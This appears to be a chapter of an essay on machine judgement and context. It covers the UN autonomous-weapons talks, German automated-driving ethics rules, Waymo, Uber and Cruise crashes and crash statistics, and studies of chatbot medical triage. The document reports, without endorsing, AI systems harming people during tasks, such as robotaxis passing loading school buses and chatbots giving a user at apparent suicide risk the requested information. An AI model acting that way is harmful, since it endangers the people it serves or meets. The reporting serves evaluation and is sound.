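Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. In September 2026, a group of experts from these governments finished three years of work on possible elements of a new instrument. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the elements require human control and judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, according to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

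That wording gives human judgement a purpose that a defender of the results view could accept. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped a reference to ethical considerations after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. That version also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. If a machine could comply with humanitarian law better than people do, this reasoning would not explain why a person still had to exercise judgement, whereas ethical considerations such as dignity and mercy would.

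The experts also defined the weapons. According to the United Nations transcript of a September session, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He distinguished between attacking a particular formation that the attackers have identified and attacking a class of targets from which the weapon selects. The definition covers weapons used in the second way and apparently excludes those used in the first. This resembles Smith's distinction between a particular object and whatever fits a description. An officer who sends a missile at three tanks she has identified has chosen those tanks, but if she sends it after any tank in the valley, she has chosen only a description.

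The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a protocol and, according to Kommersant, hoped to adopt it within a year. *Armele autonome, în centrul reuniunii ONU la Geneva* (Moise, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the conference's president proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, while the United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding agreement. The conference adopted the president's two-year timeline but left the legal form open. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and are to recommend its legal form in 2028.

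The conference did not open treaty negotiations. Governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord, according to the Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes the result as formal negotiations, but Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

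Most governments wanted more. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted 40 calling for new law, and by 2026 around 100 backed legally binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. Few of the proposals would have banned autonomous weapons altogether. Cordula Droege, a director at the ICRC, says in Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) that a treaty need not prohibit them all, but that letting machines target people crosses a moral line nobody should cross. On that view, a weapon that only shot down incoming missiles could be acceptable.

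The governments opposed to a binding treaty argue that existing law is enough. A Russian official told the conference that international law already applies fully to these weapons and needs no adaptation. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, explained to Kommersant that armies must distinguish military from civilian targets, keep harm to civilians proportionate and take precautions, however automated their weapons are. Russia also worries that rules meant for killer robots might also apply to highly automated systems that armies already use, so it wants agreement on what a treaty would cover before anyone sets a deadline for signing one. Kozyulin cites the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 as a warning because he thinks governments adopted it in haste and it changed little.

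According to Kozyulin, the United States prefers to apply existing law through testing, legal reviews of weapons and procedures for using them. Israel stresses that whether an attack is lawful depends on the circumstances and on what people contribute to it, not just on the weapon's autonomy. All three governments say the technology can make attacks more precise. Turkey also opposes a binding treaty, and told the experts that human control need not be constant and direct in every phase of a weapon's use.

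Their worry about definitions is reasonable, because the experts had to draw fine distinctions between uses of a weapon. The appeal to existing law is weaker. Austria warned the preparatory meeting that countries may interpret the law differently without common rules, and Russia wants to let states choose their own forms of human control. The claim about precision repeats Arkin's argument and needs evidence. A News notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in an attack, which makes the claim hard for outsiders to check. Governments that rely on that claim should want any agreement to require reliability and predictability, but according to Human Rights Watch, the September text no longer mentions either. A later section examines what human control achieves in practice.

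### Germany's rules for unavoidable crashes

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The commission used expected results to judge whether driverless cars should be on the road at all. It said the state should license them only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers.

The commission took a different approach to choices between one human life and another. It held that such a choice depends on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved, so engineers cannot program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. It also relied on German law, under which a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court that looks back at what she faced may find that she was not to blame. The commission did not think anyone could turn that judgement,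 made about one person after the event, into a general instruction for cars. This argument comes close to the appeal to mercy, because both depend on someone considering a particular case.

The commission still prohibited cars from distinguishing between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, yet accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These last two rules are hard to reconcile, but one way is to ask what policy people could accept before they know where they will be standing. If a crash must kill either one person in a group of six or the other five, and each is equally likely to be the one who is alone, sparing the five gives everyone a one-in-six risk of death instead of a five-in-six risk. Such a policy might cover the case of the car with two people in it and the full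 school bus. However, the commission added that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people, so a car could not save its passengers by steering into someone on the pavement.

The commission could be strict about these choices because cars rarely face them, whereas an autonomous weapon that never chose whom to kill would be useless to an army.

The German rules also deal with responsibility more easily than Sparrow could. They move it from the driver to the car's manufacturers and operators and to those who make the relevant political and legal decisions. An injured pedestrian can then sue a company in her own country, whereas a family bombed by a foreign army's weapon would usually find it much harder to hold anyone accountable, even if a treaty named the person responsible.

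## Whether missing context causes accidents in driverless cars

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a driverless taxi steering around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The taxi belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses for months, even after a software update that the company expected to fix the problem. The case is relevant to the dispute about context because a stopped school bus displays the context that other drivers need. Its flashing red lights and extended stop arm mean that children may be about to cross, and CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) notes that all 50 states require drivers to stop for these signals.

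### Waymo and the school buses

In the Atlanta incident on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus and stopped, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. Nobody was in the car to take over. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. If so, the car missed the most important cue, but a person who saw children getting off a school bus would hardly need the lights to know to stop.

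NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before. In Austin, Texas, school bus cameras had been recording such incidents, and on 20 November the school district wrote to Waymo about 19 cases since the start of the school year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the letter's description of one car that passed a bus just after a student had crossed in front of it, "while the student was still in the road". The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo refused.

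Waymo gave its explanation in a December recall filing, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

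These cars had detected the cue, since they slowed or stopped for the bus, but they failed to infer what the bus driver was doing. A bus with its stop arm out is waiting for children, so a car stopped in front of it is not blocking it. The same difficulty arose with Goodall's pedestrian at the kerb, and a better camera would not have helped in either case.

The filing also suggests that the software's priorities were wrong. The update stops it from putting moving out of the way above staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing. Suppose the software put the chance that the car was blocking the bus at 90%. Waiting would probably delay the bus by a few seconds, but driving on might hit a child. With sensible weights, even a small chance that children were crossing should have kept the car stopped. The software both misjudged the situation and weighed the risks badly, and correcting either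 fault might have prevented many of the incidents.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo had already updated between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, dated from 25 September to 14 November. The fault may not explain every incident. The faulty release dates from 20 August, but Atlanta's schools had counted six incidents since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

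The incidents continued after the update. Austin's school district reported a 20th citation on 1 December and had documented 23 incidents by late January, according to Education Week (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. It later added another Austin case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

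On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy worked and can lead to another recall. NHTSA opened this one because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

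The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. If there were 20 incidents in the 8 weeks before the update and 25 in the 24 school weeks after it, for example, the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to about 1. The real rates are not public, because NHTSA's document marks the total counts as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). But if incidents continue after a complete update, either they have some other cause or the update did not fully remove the first one.

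Waymo's statement about citations is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. Schools were closed for part of the time since March. A citation also requires somebody to record the car and report it to the police, which is easier in a city whose buses carry cameras. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim. The cars may have improved, but some incidents may also have gone unreported.

### The wrong answer on 12 January 2026

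One of the incidents after the update involved human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video. At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of a street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and both stop arms were out. The street had two lanes in each direction, with a turning lane between them. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

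While the Waymo car was stopped, three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people elsewhere give driverless vehicles information or advice. A fourth car passed the bus, on the Waymo car's side of the road, before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none hit anyone.

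The car did much of what critics of machine judgement would want. It stopped, registered its uncertainty and consulted a person. Its priorities also seem to have been sound, since it waited for an answer before moving. Its failing was that it could not interpret lights and stop arms in plain daylight, which a child could have done. The worker then wrongly answered no. The NTSB has not yet determined why, or the probable cause of the incident.

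The car may also have given the answer too much weight. Suppose it put the chance that the signals were on at 50%, and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "no", there would still be a 1% chance that the signals were on. If passing a loading bus does 10,000 times as much expected harm as waiting unnecessarily, the car should pass only when that chance is below about 0.01%. On these figures, the chance after a single "no" is a hundred times too high, and the car should have waited or asked somebody else. But a car with such a strict threshold might wait a long time behind any parked bus, which is why engineers give cars features to keep them from blocking the road.

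In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, sent to Waymo on 3 December 2025, NHTSA had already asked what role remote workers play around stopped school buses and how those workers or the software decide that a car may proceed.

The five human drivers who passed the school bus presumably knew what it was and what its lights meant. Some may not have noticed the lights, some may not have cared, and the driver behind the Waymo car may have assumed the road was clear when the Waymo moved off. Understanding what a stop arm means does not guarantee that a driver will stop for one, which complicates any simple contrast between people who understand the scene and a machine that does not. The NTSB's account lists the vehicles that passed but not those that waited, so it does not show how often human drivers pass school buses.

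### Tempe and San Francisco

Waymo's school-bus incidents caused no known injuries. Two earlier failures by other companies did cause serious harm, and investigators worked out in much more detail how the software had interpreted each scene.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself, with a safety driver on board, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the crash among the agency's completed cases. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres.

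Uber's software first classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then switched back and forth between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. She was not near a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the system's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing anywhere else. The software detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also built in a one-second delay before emergency action, to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently, and that delay used up nearly all the remaining time.

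The sensors had therefore supplied the information that mattered, but the software could not use it. The one-second delay was a separate fault because it put too much weight on avoiding false alarms. Uber had relied on the safety driver to make up for whatever the software lacked. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's poor safety management contributed.

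On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a person struck a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles per hour.

In a recall report filed the next month, Cruise said the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is usually right after an ordinary side impact. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, later found that one of the taxi's cameras had shown the woman's legs throughout, but the software had not classified or tracked her as a person after the impact. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding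 out what.

This is close to a broken-leg case. A rule that works after nearly every minor collision becomes disastrous in the rare case when somebody is under the car. Again, the sensors recorded that fact but the software could not use it. The software's priorities were probably not to blame, because Cruise had certainly not programmed its cars to treat reaching the kerb as worth dragging a pedestrian.

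Both accidents fit Smith's view, because the software could not represent a person crossing in the middle of the road or a person trapped under the car. But neither accident shows that machines cannot represent such situations. People cross outside crosswalks every day, and Uber's engineers could have allowed for it. After the San Francisco accident, Cruise changed its software to keep a car stationary following a similar collision. Engineers can fix the gaps they know about, but it is harder to know how many others remain.

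The Cruise case also shows how much these records depend on what companies disclose. Cruise's first report to NHTSA described the taxi braking and stopping after another driver's crime but left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting.

### Closed road works

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones on freeways in Arizona and California. A couple told CBS News that their car sped up as it went through one, past signs and lights, while police chased it (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's summary of the defect, the software might let a car enter a closed zone "and continue driving at speed". Waymo described more than a dozen such cases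 in its recall report, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

Waymo began installing an update on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June, according to its recall report to NHTSA (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the cars behind them. Potter reports that an officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo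 then stopped freeway rides everywhere else too. It pointed out that nobody had been hurt and that its cars had hit nothing in the construction zones on Route 101.

The cause of the November incidents is not yet public, so it is too early to say which failing was responsible. The June update was meant to help the cars detect when they were in a construction zone and avoid entering one. This suggests that the earlier software either missed the cones and signs or failed to conclude from them that the road was closed. If the same thing happened in November, the update left part of the problem unfixed, as the school-bus update seems to have done.

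The traffic break is more interesting for the argument about context, although it is only one case. Without a sign telling them to stay behind the patrol cars, drivers have to recognize that an officer weaving across an empty freeway is deliberately keeping a gap ahead of him. A driver who saw only a slow vehicle and open road ahead would try to pass. To understand the scene, the car had to infer something about the officer's intention.

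The three cars that entered the same closure also illustrate the drawback of consistency. A new release can introduce the same mistake into thousands of cars in a fleet at once, as the August 2025 release did with the school-bus fault.

Other strange scenes also caused difficulty. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because some had driven into standing water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). In June 2026, CNN found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis had allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as driving into crime scenes or through emergency road closures. Waymo replied that these incidents were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of its rides are uneventful, according to CNN's report, carried by Scripps News as *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

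### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and the child ran towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV (NHTSA, 2026). According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked before it hit her. She had minor injuries.

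A car can brake for a child only once it can detect her. Before then, it can only slow down in case a child appears, and judging when to do that requires context. On a dry road, a car braking hard needs about 4.1 metres to stop from 17 miles per hour and about 1.4 metres from 10, excluding reaction time. A driver who thought about what children do outside a school at that hour might have chosen the lower speed, while another might have been driving at 25 and looking for a parking space. Investigators have not yet determined whether the car should have been going more slowly, and the answer depends on whether the standard is a careful driver or a typical one.

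### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers'

Waymo claims that its cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers would over the same distance. The table gives the reductions it has reported. The earlier figures come from NPR and CBS News, and the later ones from Potter. The 80% is Waymo's "fivefold reduction" as a percentage.

| | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or worse | 91% fewer | 95% fewer |
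| Crashes with any injury | about 80% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 92% fewer | not given |

Researchers at Waymo, led by Kristofer Kusano, explained the method in a peer-reviewed article in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They counted the crashes that Waymo had to report to NHTSA, whoever caused them, over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the rates per mile with police-recorded rates for human drivers on the same kinds of streets in the same areas. They raised the human rate to allow for minor injuries that people do not report to the police.

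They found 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, but there were so few of these crashes that the true reduction could have been anywhere from 39% to 99%. The later figures are based on many more miles. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, and at the two million a week that NHTSA reported, they would have reached roughly 240 million by November 2026.

Waymo's own employees did this study, and the company supplies most of the data for any other study. NPR reports that outside analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports, and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's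 crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road.

The comparison would have limits even if the company were perfectly honest. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or 17 years old, so a car can easily beat it without being as safe as a sober, attentive adult. Waymo also chooses where its cars drive and can withdraw them from roads they handle badly, as it did with freeways. The peer-reviewed study covers miles driven before Waymo began offering freeway rides, so it can't be used to judge how the cars behave in freeway construction zones. Still, reductions of 80% or more are much too large for these limits to explain, so Waymo's cars very likely injure fewer people per mile than the average human driver on the streets where they operate.

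No such conclusion is possible yet about deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would be expected to have about three deaths in 240 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as people, they would have about a 5% chance of having none over that distance. A later section works out how many miles would be needed to draw a conclusion. Raw counts are also hard to interpret. For example, in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and one person died. The "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, but nearly all of it is injuries. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but they don't show how many fewer.

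### Whether both can be true

Driverless cars can have a low average crash rate and still repeatedly misread particular scenes, and Waymo's probably do. The earlier arithmetic about unfamiliar situations showed how this could happen when the misreadings cause crashes. But most of Waymo's known failures of context aren't counted in the crash rate, because they didn't cause a crash. When a car passes a loading school bus without hitting anyone, those miles are counted as safe.

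Even if some of these failures ended in injuries, the average injury rate would hardly change. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars have 0.8. Over 100 million miles, that is 400 crashes against 80. Now suppose the cars illegally pass 50 school buses over the same distance, with a 1-in-500 chance of injuring a child each time. This would add 0.1 expected injury crashes to the 80. Nobody could detect such a small difference in the crash statistics, so the parents in Austin cannot take reassurance about school buses from them.

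People crash on ordinary roads mostly because they are distracted, drunk, tired or driving too fast. A machine is never distracted by a phone, so it avoids many of these crashes without understanding much about the scene. It can therefore be much better than people at the ordinary driving that accounts for most injuries, yet worse at reading an officer's intentions.

On the results view, if robotaxis prevent 320 injury crashes and cause one or two strange ones, we should want more of them. This is a strong argument for letting the cars drive, but a poor one for letting them drive past schools in the morning before the fault is fixed, because the company could avoid that risk and keep most of the benefit by staying off a few streets for an hour or so a day. The restriction would add some risk of its own, since human drivers would make some of those trips, and they pass school buses too. The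 risk is also unevenly shared, since passengers and pedestrians all over the city gain from the lower crash rate, while the scenes the cars misread mainly endanger schoolchildren and road workers.

It is still unknown whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers even around school buses. After its November 2025 update, Waymo said it believed its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. It also said they safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Carrier Management (2026). If there are 3,000 encounters and one or two illegal passes a week, the cars fail about once in 2,000 encounters. But many of those encounters may be with buses that are driving along, and the relevant rate is how often a car passes a bus whose lights are flashing. The cameras on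 Austin's school buses record human drivers as well as Waymo's cars, so the district could calculate that rate for both if Waymo told it how many times its cars had stopped.

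## Whether language models recognise medical and suicide emergencies

People now ask chatbots whether they should go to hospital or wait. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician. Clinicians use the term triage for deciding how soon a patient needs care and what kind.

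Some emergencies are easy to recognise from a single phrase, such as "one side of his face has dropped", but others become clear only when several mild-sounding facts are considered together. Suppose a 36-year-old man with asthma is wheezing and has used his inhaler four times without relief. He can still speak in full sentences, and a blood test shows carbon dioxide only just above normal. But someone who is breathing hard should be clearing carbon dioxide faster than usual, so his level ought to be low. A slightly raised level suggests that he is tiring and may soon be unable to breathe well enough.

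### ChatGPT Health and two missed emergencies

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave a case like this to ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They ran the test within days of the launch, when the service used gpt-5-mini thinking. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, for a total of 960 responses. Each time, the service had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the right answers from published guidelines.

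The service underestimated the urgency in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), each time advising a medical visit within 24 to 48 hours. But the 64 responses covered only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The table shows how many responses underestimated the urgency of each condition.

| | Symptoms only | With measurements |
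|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The widely reported finding that the service missed about half of emergencies therefore comes mainly from one case, a man with asthma. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection), and the service did not underrate the urgency in any of its 128 responses. Including these would lower the share of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often real users get dangerous advice, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose.

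The service's explanations are more informative than the percentage. In the asthma case, it called the raised carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then played it down because the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure and the man could still speak in full sentences. The system detected the warning sign but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as the Waymo cars did when they stopped for a school bus and then drove on. In the ketoacidosis case, all five errors occurred when the message included laboratory results. One response called the patient's normal potassium and creatinine reassuring, although neither rules out ketoacidosis.

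Remarks from friends and relatives also affected the advice, but only in borderline cases. The recommended level of care changed in 13.3% of responses with a remark, compared with 3.3% without one. About half of all changes were towards less urgent care, and the physicians considered nearly all the changed advice acceptable.

### How the answer's format changed the result

OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people typically use the service and that it updates the model continuously, according to NDTV. It also said that it intended the service for conversations with several turns, according to DHInsights. The objection has some merit, because the researchers required the service to answer with one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first.

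Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much this mattered in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was not available to them in their region, so they gave the standard version of each of the 60 cases to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had the cases rewritten in the way a patient might describe them, with the same facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. The table shows how often the six models together rated the asthma and ketoacidosis cases too low.

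| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | 20.8% | 50.0% |

The prose answers looked worse partly because of the scoring. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones now, seeing someone today, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. The scale had no level for "today", so the two models that scored the answers put this advice under "24 to 48 hours". When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked the models to pick a lettered option instead, they chose the emergency department every time.

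The effect was reversed in an earlier experiment that used the researchers' own asthma case. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers, but in at most 6 of 25 when they had to choose a lettered option. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. How often a model misses emergencies with a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to what it would tell a patient.

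The physician who checked the rewrites also doubted that the asthma case was an emergency. If that physician is right, 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 errors were not errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues disagree and write that no experienced clinician would delay in such a case. Three physicians and the guidelines support their view, while the doubt comes from one physician, who co-wrote the critique. The disagreement seems more reasonable for the version without measurements, which leaves out the man's rising carbon dioxide.

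With the original prompt, the newer models sent the man to the emergency department in all 12 runs of the version that reveals his carbon dioxide level, whereas ChatGPT Health had done so in 3 of 16. The comparison is imperfect because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested only the standard version of the case. Still, it suggests that a language model can learn to recognise that a mildly abnormal reading is alarming in a man who is struggling to breathe.

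### When ordinary people describe the symptoms

A frightened person at home may leave out an important fact that a researcher's vignette would include. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to work through medical scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that used whatever method they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each group gave 600 responses.

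When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models and named a relevant condition significantly more often.

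Some of the loss occurred when participants described their cases to the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, which suggests that they had not received all the facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete account, which the participant later added to in only 7 cases. Participants also had trouble using the models' suggestions, which accounted for the rest of the loss. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and participants were hardly any better than chance at choosing the correct ones.

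Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions when a patient's account is incomplete. A good triage nurse who hears only "I feel dizzy" asks what else is wrong, because weakness on one side of the body would require an ambulance, while a missed meal might require only food and rest. Hua and colleagues tested this skill with cases that reveal a patient's story in stages. They gave 11 models 269 messages, in 74 of which the right response was to ask for more information. The models did so only 19.0% of the time, or 33.5% when given a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.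 They mostly recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. In a real conversation this can do harm, because a patient told to book an appointment may never mention a weak arm.

Another 51 messages described patients who needed care the same day or immediately. The table shows how often some of the models missed these patients and how often they recommended urgent care to patients who did not need it, first without the short instruction and then with it.

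| | Urgent cases missed | Urgent care advised wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% → 9.8% | 18.3% → 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% → 13.7% | 10.1% → 8.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% → 23.5% | 14.2% → 8.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9% → 19.6% | 20.2% → 6.4% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 86.3% → 56.9% | 1.8% → 0.5% |

An instruction to be safe made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash Lite miss more urgent cases. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medicine, missed the most of any model. GPT-5.5 did best with the instruction, missing 9.8% of urgent cases, but it also raised many false alarms. If 20 in every 1,000 users needed urgent care, GPT-5.5 would correctly send about 18 of them to it and wrongly send about 160 others. Only one in ten of its urgent warnings would be right, so users might learn to ignore them.

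The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified every answer, including its own, although two human reviewers mostly agreed with its classifications. Hua and colleagues also cut answers off at about 225 words, which may have removed urgent advice from the end of some.

Missing information accounts for part of the problem. On half of the test cases, models given the short instruction averaged 58% accuracy over all messages and 74% on the last message of each case, by which time the patient had told everything. About a quarter of the final answers were still wrong, and the final messages contained a different mix of cases.

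### Suicide risk and psychiatric emergencies

Someone who is thinking of suicide may not say so. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025) reports tests of how chatbots respond to indirect signs of danger. In one test message, a user mentions having just lost a job and then asks for local information that would be harmless to give a tourist. Together, the two sentences suggest that the user may be planning suicide. Several chatbots, including ones sold for therapy, expressed sympathy about the job and then supplied the information.

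Moore and colleagues gave similar messages for delusions, mania and other conditions to both the models and human therapists. The therapists responded appropriately about 93% of the time, compared with about 80% or less for GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models. An exam question about warning signs would probably have missed this fault, since a model can state that job loss raises the risk of suicide and still answer a user who mentions losing a job as if they were only asking about local geography.

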